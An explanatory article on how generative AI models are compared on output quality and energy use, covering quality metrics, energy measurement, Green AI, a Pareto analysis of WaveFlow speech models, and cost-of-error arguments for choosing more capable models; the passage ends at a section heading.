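# Energy Use and Output Quality in Choosing Generative Models

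## How output quality and energy use are measured

A generative model is a trained computer system that produces new text, images, sound or video. Researchers and buyers usually compare these models by output quality, meaning how accurate the answers are or how good the pictures and voices seem. Building and running the models also takes electricity, and models of similar quality can differ widely in how much they use. In *Energy Consumption of Deep Generative Audio Models*, Douwes, Esling and Briot (2021) reviewed twenty-five research papers on sound synthesis, found none that took energy into account, and proposed comparing models on quality and energy together. An opposing view is that the most capable model is nearly always the right one to use, however much electricity it needs. Weighing these views requires some knowledge of what quality scores and energy figures measure.

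### Training and inference

A developer first trains a model, which means running large amounts of example data through it and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) until the results are good. This takes the training energy, once. Afterwards every answer, image or sound clip takes some more electricity, the inference energy. Over a model's life:

total energy = training energy + (number of outputs × inference energy per output)

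Energy use is reported in joules or watt-hours. A one-watt device uses one joule in a second and one watt-hour (Wh) in an hour, so 1 Wh is 3,600 joules, and 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. If training a model took one million kWh, it would add 1 Wh per answer over a billion answers, but only 0.01 Wh over a hundred billion. For widely used language models, most of the energy therefore tends to go to inference, the process of generating answers. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) put inference at up to 90% of life-cycle energy in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*. For a research model that few people ever run, training tends to use most of the energy.

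### Measures of quality

The usual measure of a language model's output quality is its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) used seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. Most of the question-and-answer tests counted only an exact match with the reference answer as correct, and for the coding test the researchers ran the program the model had written. They also capped each output at roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the test. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Answers cut off by the cap counted as wrong, so scores depend partly on the output limit. This matters most for models in reasoning mode, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.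 Switching that mode on raised the average share of cut-off outputs from 3% to 17%. Scores can also be too high if the questions were in the model's training data, which is why Yang and Armour included competition problems from 2026. Benchmark accuracy is also of little use for judging open-ended work, where there is no single right answer.

Speech and music have no single correct output, so researchers ask people to rate them. In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners hear samples one at a time and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the researchers average the ratings. The average depends heavily on what else the listeners heard, so it isn't an absolute grade. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 speech systems that listeners had already rated together and recruited 200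 new listeners to rate progressively smaller groups of the best ones. One system lost 1.28 points when listeners heard it only alongside the top eleven, five of which were recordings of real people. People tend to use the whole scale, so the weakest system in a strong group gets a low score. The same effect may explain why published scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022, although those tests also used different listeners and sentences.

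Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) review guidelines for the field in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* and conclude that MOS values from separate tests cannot be compared, so two systems must be rated in the same test. They add that basic MOS tests have become saturated, meaning they no longer separate good systems well, and that "naturalness", the quality listeners most often rate, is poorly defined. Some papers also report a MOS predicted by software, without listeners. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has a standard for distinguishing these kinds of score, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*.

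For images, a common automatic measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. Software first passes every image through InceptionV3, an image-recognition network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. It then computes the mean (μ) and the covariance (Σ, a table of how the features vary together) for the real batch, r, and the generated batch, g. The distance is:

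FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the table. A value of zero means the two batches have the same mean and covariance, so lower values are better. The Fréchet audio distance applies the same formula to sound, with features from a network trained on audio.

Both distances describe a whole batch and cannot score a single image or clip. FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, and it misses any flaw that the InceptionV3 features do not reflect. It also depends on the choice of reference images and the number of images. Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) compared 17 image models in *The Hidden Cost of an Image*. They had no agreed reference set, so they assembled 1,100 photographs and compared 396 generated images per model against them. FID normally uses 2,048 InceptionV3 features per image, and 396 images are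 too few to estimate how that many features vary together. Small samples also tend to inflate FID, so modest differences between their models' scores deserve little weight.

### How researchers measure energy

Energy is power multiplied by time. A chip's power draw changes from moment to moment, so measurement software reads it at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. A chip that draws 400 watts for half an hour and then 600 watts for another half hour has used 500 Wh.

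Most generative models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and power readings usually come from a sensor on the GPU itself. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour compared sensor readings from more than 70 GPUs made by NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, with those from an external meter. The error was about 5% of the reading, rather than the 5 watts given in NVIDIA's documentation. On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre chips, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time. A driver update in 2023 added instantaneous readings, but according to *PowerSensor3* (2025) new values still arrive only about ten times a second. Long, steady runs can therefore be measured much more reliably than short ones.

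Zeus, one of two software tools that recur in the studies of energy and quality, measures the energy use of GPUs. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it on a server that is handling many requests at once, where the energy of any one request is hard to isolate. They send in all the requests, wait until the server is full, and divide the energy it uses while full by the number of tokens it produces in that time. They then multiply by the average length of an answer to get the energy per answer. For images, they divide the energy of a batch by the number of images in it.

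The other tool, CodeCarbon, adds estimates for the computer's ordinary processor and memory. When it cannot read the hardware, it assumes half of the chip's rated maximum power (*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, 2026). Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested CodeCarbon on 50 models by plugging a workstation into a cheap household energy meter and pointing a camera at the display. CodeCarbon's estimates were 20–30% too low throughout, because software cannot measure the energy lost in the power supply or used by cooling and peripheral devices. An earlier comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), found that CodeCarbon reported 96% of the metered energy in one experiment and 80% in another, while a rival tool reported as little as 13%.

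If a method undercounts every model's energy use by a similar amount, it affects their ranking little. Multiplying running time by the chip's rated power distorts the ranking more. In Fischer's tests, the errors from this method ranged from −40% to +40%. It overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones, which made large models look more efficient than they were. Chung and colleagues found that it overestimated energy use by a factor of up to 4.1.

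When people outside the company cannot run a model, they have to estimate its energy use from its size or the number of tokens it processes. The simplest formula assigns a fixed amount of energy to each input token and each output token, with values that researchers fit to measurements of one model. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues built a more elaborate formula from the models' structure, which predicted the energy use of 13 language models with an average error of about 12%. Parameter count alone is a weak guide to energy use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image model with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than one with 8.1 billion, largely because it refined each image in 50 steps while the larger model took 28.

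### What each boundary leaves out

An energy figure also depends on which equipment the researchers count. For example, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that ran Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025.

| Boundary | What it counts | What it leaves out | Median Gemini text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only | AI chips while they work | Ordinary processors and memory, standby machines, cooling | 0.14 Wh |
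| Whole server | Also the server's ordinary processor and memory | Standby machines, cooling, power conversion | 0.20 Wh |
| Whole data centre | Also standby machines, cooling and power conversion | Training, outside networks, the user's own device | 0.24 Wh |

The full energy figure is about 1.7 times the figure for the chips alone. When Elsworth and colleagues used the method of a typical benchmark study, counting only the chips and only the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh for the same median prompt. The factor of 1.7 comes from one company with unusually efficient data centres, and a median is a poor guide to the energy used by long requests.

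Many studies of published models, including Yang and Armour's, count only the GPU's energy use. This is reasonable when every model runs on the same machine, since the remaining overhead is roughly similar, but it can mislead when the machines differ. Yang and Armour compared the GB10, a small desktop chip that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, with a large workstation GPU. For the same work, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the workstation GPU when they counted only the GPU part, but 1.03 times as much when they counted the whole chip package.

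### Why a model has no fixed energy per token

Even with the measurement boundary settled, a single model can use very different amounts of energy per token. Elsworth and colleagues cite two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B that differ by a factor of about six.

Batching, which means serving many requests together, usually has the largest influence on energy per token. To write one more token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it is working on a hundred answers at once, one reading serves all of them, and power draw rises much less than output. Yang and Armour ran seven configurations (each a model together with its settings) on a server with eight H100 chips, first with a full load and then with one request at a time. Handling requests singly raised energy per token by a factor of 6.6 on average, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5. Batching can also change which of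 two models uses less energy. In the 2025 benchmark by Chung and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small used less energy than Phi-3 Mini once batches were large, although Mini has about half as many parameters. Mini needed more memory per request, so it could not handle as many together.

Memory also explains why long outputs use more energy per token. As a model writes, it stores results for every earlier token in the text, and this store (the KV cache) grows with each new one. Longer texts leave room for fewer simultaneous requests and give the chip more to read at each step. For Qwen 3 32B, a model that can run with or without reasoning, Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token in ordinary chat, where up to 512 requests fitted in a batch. On reasoning problems, only 128 fitted, and the model used 0.312 joules per token. The reasoning answers were also eleven times as long, so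 each one took 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a chat answer.

Energy use also depends on the chip. In the same 2026 measurements, NVIDIA's newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons on language models, with a median saving of 35%, but the H100 sometimes used less under strict speed requirements. Yang and Armour found that one set of configurations used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other machines as on their reference GPU. The ranking of the configurations hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99, which suggests that a comparison made on one machine can be applied to another.

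The last factor is number format, the precision with which the chip stores the model's parameters. Going from 16 bits per number (BF16) to 8 (FP8) cut energy use by 27% in Yang and Armour's fully loaded tests, with almost no change in scores. In small batches, converting the numbers can use more energy than the lower precision saves. Chung and colleagues found that FP8 used 13–56% more energy with 8 to 16 requests at a time. 8-bit storage also made most of the image models that Bertazzini and colleagues tested less efficient.

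### Domination and the Pareto frontier

With a quality score and an energy figure for each model, some comparisons settle themselves. One model dominates another if it is at least as good, uses no more energy, and is strictly better on one of the two. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Quality (out of 100) | Energy per answer |
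|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 Wh |
| B | 75 | 0.5 Wh |
| C | 72 | 1.5 Wh |
| D | 82 | 4.0 Wh |

Model B dominates C because it scores higher and uses a third of the energy. No model dominates A, which uses the least energy, or D, which scores highest, so the frontier consists of A, B and D. The frontier does not determine which of the three to choose, but it shows the marginal energy, which is the extra energy needed for one more point of quality. Moving from A to B takes 0.02 Wh per point, and moving from B to D takes 0.5 Wh.

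Only some measurement errors change the frontier. Multiplying all four energy figures by 1.7, to cover the rest of the data centre, does not change which models dominate others. But if the tester had run C one request at a time and the other three in full batches, correcting for that with Yang and Armour's average factor of 6.6 would reduce C's figure to about 0.23 Wh, and no other model would then dominate it.

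## The case for judging models on quality and energy together

Drawing a Pareto frontier requires both quality and energy figures for every model, but in the late 2010s most AI researchers published only accuracy. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued in *Green AI* that this habit was shaping the whole field, because if conferences and leaderboards reward accuracy alone, researchers have good reason to use more computing power and little reason to use less. Two years later Douwes, Esling and Briot applied the argument to generative models and reported both figures for one speech system.

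### Green AI

Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI gave the name Red AI to research that reaches record accuracy through massive computing power. The computing power behind leading systems grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. To see how common the practice was, they took 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers at ACL (language processing), 80% at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% at CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a gain in efficiency. The NeurIPS share was 55%, because many papers there include proofs of how fast a method converges. Although the sample was small, it showed a large imbalance toward accuracy.

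They described the cost of a research result, R, with a simple formula:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments researchers run to tune the model. Doubling any of them doubles the total computation. H is easy to overlook because researchers often report little about the runs before the final one. In one project, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a better design.

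The spending also brings diminishing returns. Performance rises at best with the logarithm of a model's size, according to work that Schwartz and colleagues cite, and they report similar patterns for training data and for the number of experiments. If Q is quality and C is the amount of computing, the relation is roughly:

Q = a + b × log C

Here a and b are constants, so every equal gain in quality multiplies the computing by the same factor. The image recognition model ResNeXt needed almost 35% more arithmetic than the earlier ResNet and improved accuracy by 0.5%. Ten such steps would take about twenty times the arithmetic (1.35 to the tenth power) and improve accuracy by 5%.

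Spending on this scale excludes researchers with small budgets. Training Grover, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, took 256 of Google's specialised chips for two weeks and cost an estimated $25,000. Nobody with a single GPU could reproduce the best results of BERT, a leading language model of the time. Students and academics, especially in emerging economies, could not compete on accuracy however good their ideas were. Schwartz and colleagues wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a paper that a top conference might accept. A leading model in 2026 costs far more than their 2019 figures, which if anything strengthens this part of the argument.

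They proposed that authors publish a "price tag" for each result, preferably the number of floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications the computer performs), and show how accuracy changes with the computing budget. They also wanted reviewers to give credit for efficiency even when a paper set no record. They rejected electricity as the measure because the reading depends on the chip, which makes comparisons between laboratories unfair. The number of operations doesn't depend on the chip, but it leaves out the energy that memory uses. The objection to electricity also looks weaker now that Yang and Armour have found that the ranking of models hardly changes from one machine to another.

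Schwartz and colleagues did not want to stop expensive research, and they called Green AI an "option not an exclusive mandate". They wrote that such research had made valuable contributions and that extra spending still brought gains, though diminishing ones. *Towards Green AI with tensor networks* (2022), a paper on a mathematical technique for cutting computation, also argues that researchers should evaluate algorithms on both accuracy and efficiency.

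### Energy in audio research

Douwes, Esling and Briot surveyed twenty-five audio papers and found that few contained enough detail for anyone else to work out the energy use. Some gave the training time per step or the speed of generation, but only five gave both the type of chip and the total training time.

Douwes and colleagues estimated the training energy of those five models by multiplying the rated power of the chips by their number and by the hours of training. FloWaveNet, a speech model, trained on one 300-watt GPU for 272 hours, which comes to 81.6 kWh, or nearly a week of an average American's electricity use. The lowest estimate was 24 kWh, for WaveGAN. These figures exclude all the trial runs, the H in the Green AI formula.

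They then checked one estimate by training SING, a model that generates musical notes, on their own hardware. Using measurement software, they recorded 64.8 kWh for the full run, compared with their estimate of 52 kWh for the original chips. They called the measured figure slightly higher, but it was 25% higher than an estimate they had intended as a worst case. They concluded that authors should record the energy themselves.

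Audio researchers overlooked other harms as well as energy use. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) reviewed 884 papers and found that 65% mentioned possible benefits of the work and fewer than 10% mentioned any harm.

Energy figures alone are not enough to choose a model, since heavy models with large training sets are often more accurate. Douwes and colleagues asked, "is this gain worth the additional energy consumption?" To answer this, they used the Pareto frontier, which gives quality and energy equal importance.

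They first tried this in *A multi-objective approach for sustainable generative audio models* (July 2021), an early version of the study. Three of the five models had mean opinion scores. To make the scores comparable, they divided each one by the score that real recordings received in the same listening test. FloWaveNet reached 85% of the real recordings' score, SING 73% and WaveGAN 59%. For training, they compared quality with estimated carbon emissions, and all three models were on the frontier because the better ones had higher emissions. For generation, they used the number of parameters as a stand-in for energy, and SING dominated WaveGAN.

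This comparison was weak because the three models had learned from different recordings, SING from musical notes and FloWaveNet from speech, and different listeners had rated them. In the October version of the study, Douwes and colleagues wrote that comparing opinion scores from different papers was not meaningful, and looked for one model with many versions that listeners had rated together.

### The WaveFlow comparison

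Douwes and colleagues chose WaveFlow, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that turns a spectrogram (a chart of the frequencies in a sound over time) into audible speech. In *WaveFlow*, Ping, Peng and colleagues (2019) had built it in several sizes, trained on about 24 hours of recordings of one woman's voice, and had paid online workers to rate the results. Douwes and colleagues took the opinion scores from that paper and added their own energy figures for five versions. They estimated the energy used in training with four GPUs and Carbontracker, a program that monitors a training run and predicts its total consumption. For generation, they measured the energy one GPU used to produce ten clips of ten seconds each.

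| Version | Parameters | Mean opinion score | Training energy | Generation energy per 100 s of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 million | 4.26 | 408 kWh | 1.35 Wh |
| 2 | 5.9 million | 4.32 | 438 kWh | 1.38 Wh |
| 3 | 12.8 million | 4.34 | 725 kWh | 2.38 Wh |
| 4 | 22.3 million | 4.38 | 645 kWh | 2.51 Wh |
| 5 | 86.2 million | 4.43 | 1,011 kWh | 3.87 Wh |

The score rises by 0.17 points, or 4%, from the smallest version to the largest, while training energy rises 2.5-fold and generation energy 2.9-fold. Training version 2 took as much energy as generating about a year of continuous speech with it.

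In training, version 4 dominates version 3 because it scores higher and used 80 kWh less. In generation, version 3 uses slightly less energy than version 4, so no version dominates version 3 and all five are on the frontier.

Version 3 is on the frontier, but it is still not a sensible choice for generation. Going from version 2 to version 3 takes an extra 1.00 Wh per 100 seconds of sound and gains 0.02 points. Going on to version 4 takes only another 0.13 Wh and gains twice as much, so anyone who accepts the first increase in energy should accept the second. The most efficient upgrade in the table is from version 1 to version 2, which adds 0.06 points for 7% more training energy and 2% more generation energy. Version 2 has the same number of parameters as version 1 but builds up the sound in more steps.

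Other models in the same listening test give stronger evidence for judging on two criteria, because some that tied on quality differed greatly in speed. Ping and colleagues also rated WaveGlow, an earlier speech system. Its largest version had 268 million parameters and took a month to train. It scored 4.32, the same as version 2 of WaveFlow, which had 5.9 million parameters. On the same chip, WaveGlow generated speech 8 times faster than real time and WaveFlow 43 times faster. WaveNet, another earlier system, matched the largest WaveFlow at 4.43 but took more than eight minutes to produce one second of sound, which the largest WaveFlow produced in about an eighth of a second.

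Running time is only a rough guide to energy, but WaveNet and the WaveFlow version that matches its score of 4.43 differ in speed by a factor of about 4,000. WaveNet has only 4.6 million parameters, about a nineteenth as many as that version of WaveFlow, so the parameter count that Douwes and her co-authors used in July would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

When researchers report energy use beside quality scores, readers can still compare models on quality alone. They can also see that some models use far more energy than others without sounding better.

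### How well the WaveFlow result holds up

The quality scores and energy figures in the table come from different copies of the models. Ping and colleagues trained the rated copies on eight GPUs with in-house software, while Douwes and colleagues measured energy using a public version of the program with the same settings. Nobody rated the speech from the public version. If it is worse, the scores are too high for the energy figures beside them. The error would probably be similar for all five models, so their order would stay the same.

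Training length causes a bigger problem. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the model learns from a small batch of examples. Ping and colleagues trained the small versions for three million steps, the medium one for two million, and the largest for only one million because they ran short of time. Douwes and colleagues based their energy figures on the same schedule. Dividing each training figure by the number of steps gives a fairer comparison:

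| Version | Training steps | Training energy per million steps | Likelihood score after one million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 136 kWh | 4.935 |
| 2 | 3 million | 146 kWh | 4.954 |
| 3 | 3 million | 242 kWh | 5.007 |
| 4 | 2 million | 322 kWh | 5.028 |
| 5 | 1 million | 1,011 kWh | 5.101 |

Douwes and colleagues list version 3's size under both two and three million steps. The original paper gives three million, which is also the only figure that fits the energy data. With two million, version 3 would have used more energy per step than the larger version 4.

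Version 4 uses a third more energy per training step than version 3, and dominates it in the published table only because it trained for fewer steps. Ping and colleagues noticed only slight improvement in the small versions after two million steps. Version 3 could have stopped there, at about 484 kWh, with nearly the same sound quality, and version 4 would no longer have dominated it. The finding is still partly right, since version 3's last million steps used a lot of energy for little gain, but that is a result of the training schedule and does not make version 3 a worse design.

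The likelihood scores in the table support this reading. They measure how well each version predicts real recordings that it did not train on, and higher is better. Ping and colleagues calculated all of them after one million steps. At that point both energy and likelihood rise with every version, so no version is better than another on both measures. Comparing the versions at equal training length also makes the largest one look much more energy-intensive. Three million steps would have taken it about 3,030 kWh, more than seven times as much as version 1.

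The opinion scores are uncertain as well. Ping and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±0.13 for version 3 and ±0.09 for version 4, and the two scores differ by only 0.04, so listeners may not prefer version 4. Even the 0.17-point gap between the smallest and largest versions has a margin of error of about 0.16, if the two sets of ratings are independent. The steady rise in likelihood makes it more plausible that the larger versions are better.

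A 4% gain is not necessarily small, either. Real recordings scored 4.56 in the same test, so the largest version closed more than half of the 0.30-point gap between the smallest version and real speech.

Douwes and colleagues' energy figures are stronger evidence for judging models on quality and energy together than their Pareto plots are. The last 0.05 points of quality took 57% more training energy, even after the researchers had halved the number of steps. The Pareto plots rule out only one version of five, only in training, and for a reason related to the schedule, so they do not support the researchers' statement that their method can "drastically change the significance of the results".

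### Later work

Douwes, Bindi and colleagues extended the approach in *Is quality enough?*, a large-scale evaluation of audio models that included energy consumption, presented in 2023 at ICASSP, a major signal processing conference. Douwes's doctoral thesis, *On the Environmental Impact of Deep Generative Models for Audio* (2023), developed the Pareto method for models that generate raw sound and proposed ways to reduce the energy that models use in generation. Its stated aim was to bring a model's energy footprint "at the same level of interest as the sound quality". The thesis jury included Emma Strubell, whose estimates of the energy used to train language models had prompted much of the early debate, including Green AI.

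Energy readings depend on the chip, which is why Schwartz and colleagues decided against using electricity as a measure in 2019. Douwes and Serizel then addressed this problem in *Normalizing energy consumption for hardware-independent evaluation* (2024). *Diffused Responsibility* (2025), by other researchers, extended the Pareto comparison to seven models that generate sound from text. Measurement remains an open problem. A doctoral project that Douwes co-directs at the Laboratoire d'Informatique et des Systèmes in Marseille, *IA frugale pour une estimation systématique de l'empreinte environnementale* (2026), will work on systematic estimates of the footprint of neural networks until 2029.

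### Choosing the least energy that is good enough

A Pareto frontier usually leaves several models to choose from. A stricter view gives one answer: decide what quality the task needs, then take the model that meets it with the least energy. For a model m with energy use E(m) and quality Q(m), and a required quality q, the rule is:

minimise E(m), subject to Q(m) ≥ q

The "good enough" rule goes further than the arguments that led up to it. Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficient research to earn more credit but left room for research that uses a lot of computing. Douwes and colleagues gave quality and energy equal importance but did not say which model on the frontier to pick. The closest precedent in either group's work is the engineering Schwartz and colleagues describe, in which designers make a model small enough for a phone or fast enough to caption images for blind users as they appear.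 Those designers look for the best quality within a limit on computing, whereas the "good enough" rule starts from a minimum quality.

For generation with WaveFlow, the rule selects version 2 if the requirement is 4.30 points and version 5, which uses 2.8 times as much energy, if it is 4.40. The buyer doesn't have to decide how much energy a point of quality is worth, as they would with any method that trades one against the other. The rule also leads to a defensible choice if "good enough" means that listeners can't reliably tell the model from the best one available. Version 2 scored 0.11 points less than version 5, with a margin of error of about 0.13, and used 36% as much energy in generation and 43% as much in training. A larger listening test might still find a difference.

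The drawback is that the choice depends on where the buyer sets the quality requirement. Raising it from 4.32 to 4.33 moves the choice from version 2 to version 3 and increases generation energy by 72%, for a difference that no listener could hear. Lowering it to 4.25 selects version 1, even though version 2 sounds better for 2% more energy. A fixed requirement such as 4.30 is also meaningful only within the listening test that produced it, so it is better to set the requirement relative to the same listeners' ratings of real recordings.

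The rule makes most sense when quality above the requirement has no value. For example, a voice that reads out train platforms only has to be clear. The rule is much harder to apply when the buyer cannot tell in advance what quality is sufficient, or cannot recognise a bad answer.

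## The case for choosing the most capable model

The "good enough" rule gives no credit for quality above the buyer's requirement. Another approach is to put a price on each mistake and pay for better answers as long as they cost less than the mistakes they prevent. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) applied this approach to language models and concluded that people who automate meaningful human work should typically "use the most powerful available model". Even the best reasoning models of the time cost between one and ten cents per question, and a wrong answer usually costs much more.

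Zellinger and Thomson do not discuss energy, but their running cost is the price the provider charges, which has to cover chips and staff as well as electricity. If that price is small compared with the cost of a mistake, the cost of the electricity is even smaller.

### Putting a price on mistakes

For each model, the buyer adds up four costs per question:

total cost = C + λ_E × e + λ_L × L + λ_A × a

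C is the price of generating the answer, e is the share of wrong answers, L is the waiting time, and a is the share of questions the system declines to answer. The three λ values are the prices the buyer sets for one mistake, one second of delay and one unanswered question. The price of a mistake is the most the buyer would pay to avoid it. The best model has the lowest total.

The cost of mistakes and delays depends on the job. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a mistake in a hospital's medical notes costs more than $100, while a minute's delay costs perhaps $1. For an online shop's search engine, a mistake might cost $1, but an extra tenth of a second of delay drives customers away.

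They also show how to estimate the price of a mistake, using medical diagnosis. A malpractice claim costs about $500,000 on average, and two-thirds of claims follow a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim about once in 100,000 diagnoses and gets roughly one diagnosis in 100 wrong. The expected cost of one error is therefore:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true cost is probably higher.

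### The break-even rule

Suppose a strong model costs C_s per answer and has an error rate of e_s, and a weaker one costs C_w and has an error rate of e_w. Leaving aside delay and unanswered questions, the strong model has the lower total cost when:

C_s + λ_E × e_s < C_w + λ_E × e_w

Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

C_s − C_w < λ_E × (e_w − e_s)

A more capable model is worth its extra cost when a mistake costs more than the extra cost per answer divided by the fall in the error rate. If the model costs 2 cents more per answer and cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%, this threshold is 10 cents. If it cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, the threshold is $2.

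The same calculation works for energy. Among the four invented models used earlier to explain the Pareto frontier, model D scored 82 and used 4.0 Wh per answer, while model B scored 75 and used 0.5 Wh. If the scores are percentages of correct answers and electricity costs $0.10 per kWh (an assumed rate, used from here on), D costs $0.00035 more per answer and makes seven fewer mistakes per hundred answers. D is therefore the better choice when a mistake costs more than half a cent, although it uses eight times as much energy as B.

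The rule never selects a dominated model, because the model that dominates it always has a lower total. As the weight on mistakes rises, the choice moves along the frontier towards models that are more accurate but use more energy.

### The test on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson gave six models 500 problems with numeric answers from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark that grades mathematics problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. Three of the models were reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) and three were not (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama). Llama 3.1 405B checked each answer against the known solution. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

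| Comparison | Price of delay | The costlier option wins once a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models against others | None | $0.01 to $0.20 |
| Reasoning models against others | Up to $5 a minute | $10 |
| Reasoning models against others | $10 a minute | $100 |
| One large model against a cascade | None | $0.10 |
| One large model against a cascade | $0.50 a minute | $10 |
| One large model against a cascade | $10 a minute | $1,000 |

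The top row is a range because Zellinger and Thomson give $0.01 in their abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in their chart and discussion of the results. Even $0.20 is low, since a mistake that takes five minutes to redo costs more than that if the person redoing the work earns over $2.40 an hour. Delay affects the result much more. When someone paid $600 an hour has to wait for the answer, reasoning is worthwhile only for mistakes that cost over $100.

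These thresholds apply to hard problems, where reasoning removes many errors. On easy problems a cheap model is already right nearly every time, so reasoning adds little and the threshold rises. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-of-Pass* that the best type of model depends on the task. They calculated the expected cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, and they counted a human expert as an alternative wherever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.000048 per correct answer, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini.

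Zellinger and Thomson object that this method assumes a model will eventually succeed if the user keeps asking. In practice, a model that gets a question wrong may well get it wrong again, and the user needs some way to recognise the right answer. The objection does not affect the finding that small models are enough for simple arithmetic.

### Cheap model first, costly one if needed

A cascade, a common way to save money and energy, sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a costly model only if the cheap one seems unsure. Zellinger and Thomson measured confidence by asking the cheap model whether its answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes". They built three cascades, all with Qwen3 235B as the costly model, tuned them on 250 problems and tested them on another 250. When delay cost nothing and a mistake cost more than $0.10, sending every question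 straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade.

One cascade did much better. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the cascade beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when a mistake cost as much as $10,000. This was surprising because Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B when each worked alone. The explanation lies in the formula for a cascade's error rate:

e_cascade = (1 − p) × e_small + p × e_big + Cov(D, mistakes of big) − Cov(D, mistakes of small)

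p is the share of questions passed on, and D marks those questions. If the system passed questions on at random, both covariances would be zero and the error rate would be an average of the two models' rates. The last term lowers the error rate, and it is large when the first model passes on the questions it got wrong. Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the three at spotting its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers in the experiment, which Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge may have made it look slightly better.

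The experiment is a weak test of cascades as a way to save energy. Qwen3 cost $0.88 per million output tokens, while the models treated as cheap cost $0.90, $3.00 and $8.00. Qwen3 cost more per answer only because it wrote many more tokens, so these cascades could save less than one that starts with a truly small model. The result for Llama 3.1 405B also shows that a cascade can be the better choice at almost any price of error if its first model detects its own mistakes.

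### What an answer costs in electricity

The two largest chatbot providers have published energy figures that support the case for capable models. In *Inference Water and Energy Use* (December 2026), Chun, Donnelly and colleagues reported that the median query to OpenAI's ChatGPT or its coding agent Codex used 0.33 Wh in July 2026. They sampled 0.1% of queries, including images and audio, and traced each one to the servers that handled it. They then combined hourly GPU readings with records from three cloud companies that run more than a quarter of OpenAI's inference capacity. The figure includes cooling, electrical losses and idle machines, but not training, which they treat separately. It is somewhat higher than the 0.24 Wh that Elsworth and colleagues measured for Google's median Gemini text prompt.

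At $0.10 per kWh, one dollar buys the electricity for about 30,000 median OpenAI queries or 42,000 median Gemini prompts. Suppose a better model used ten times as much energy as the median OpenAI query. The extra 3 Wh would cost $0.0003 per answer. If the model prevented only one mistake in a hundred answers, the extra electricity would be worth buying as long as the average mistake cost more than 3 cents.

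Other estimates are similar. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of inference energy from 13 sources and converted them to a common boundary. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agreed within a factor of 1.8. An error of that size would move the 3-cent threshold to about 5 cents at most.

These medians describe typical queries, though, and are poor evidence of how much energy the most capable models use. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Their figure would still be 0.24 Wh if every model ranked higher used ten times as much energy. Google also builds smaller versions of its models that cost less to run, and one of these may have handled that prompt.

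### Why the average is much higher than the median

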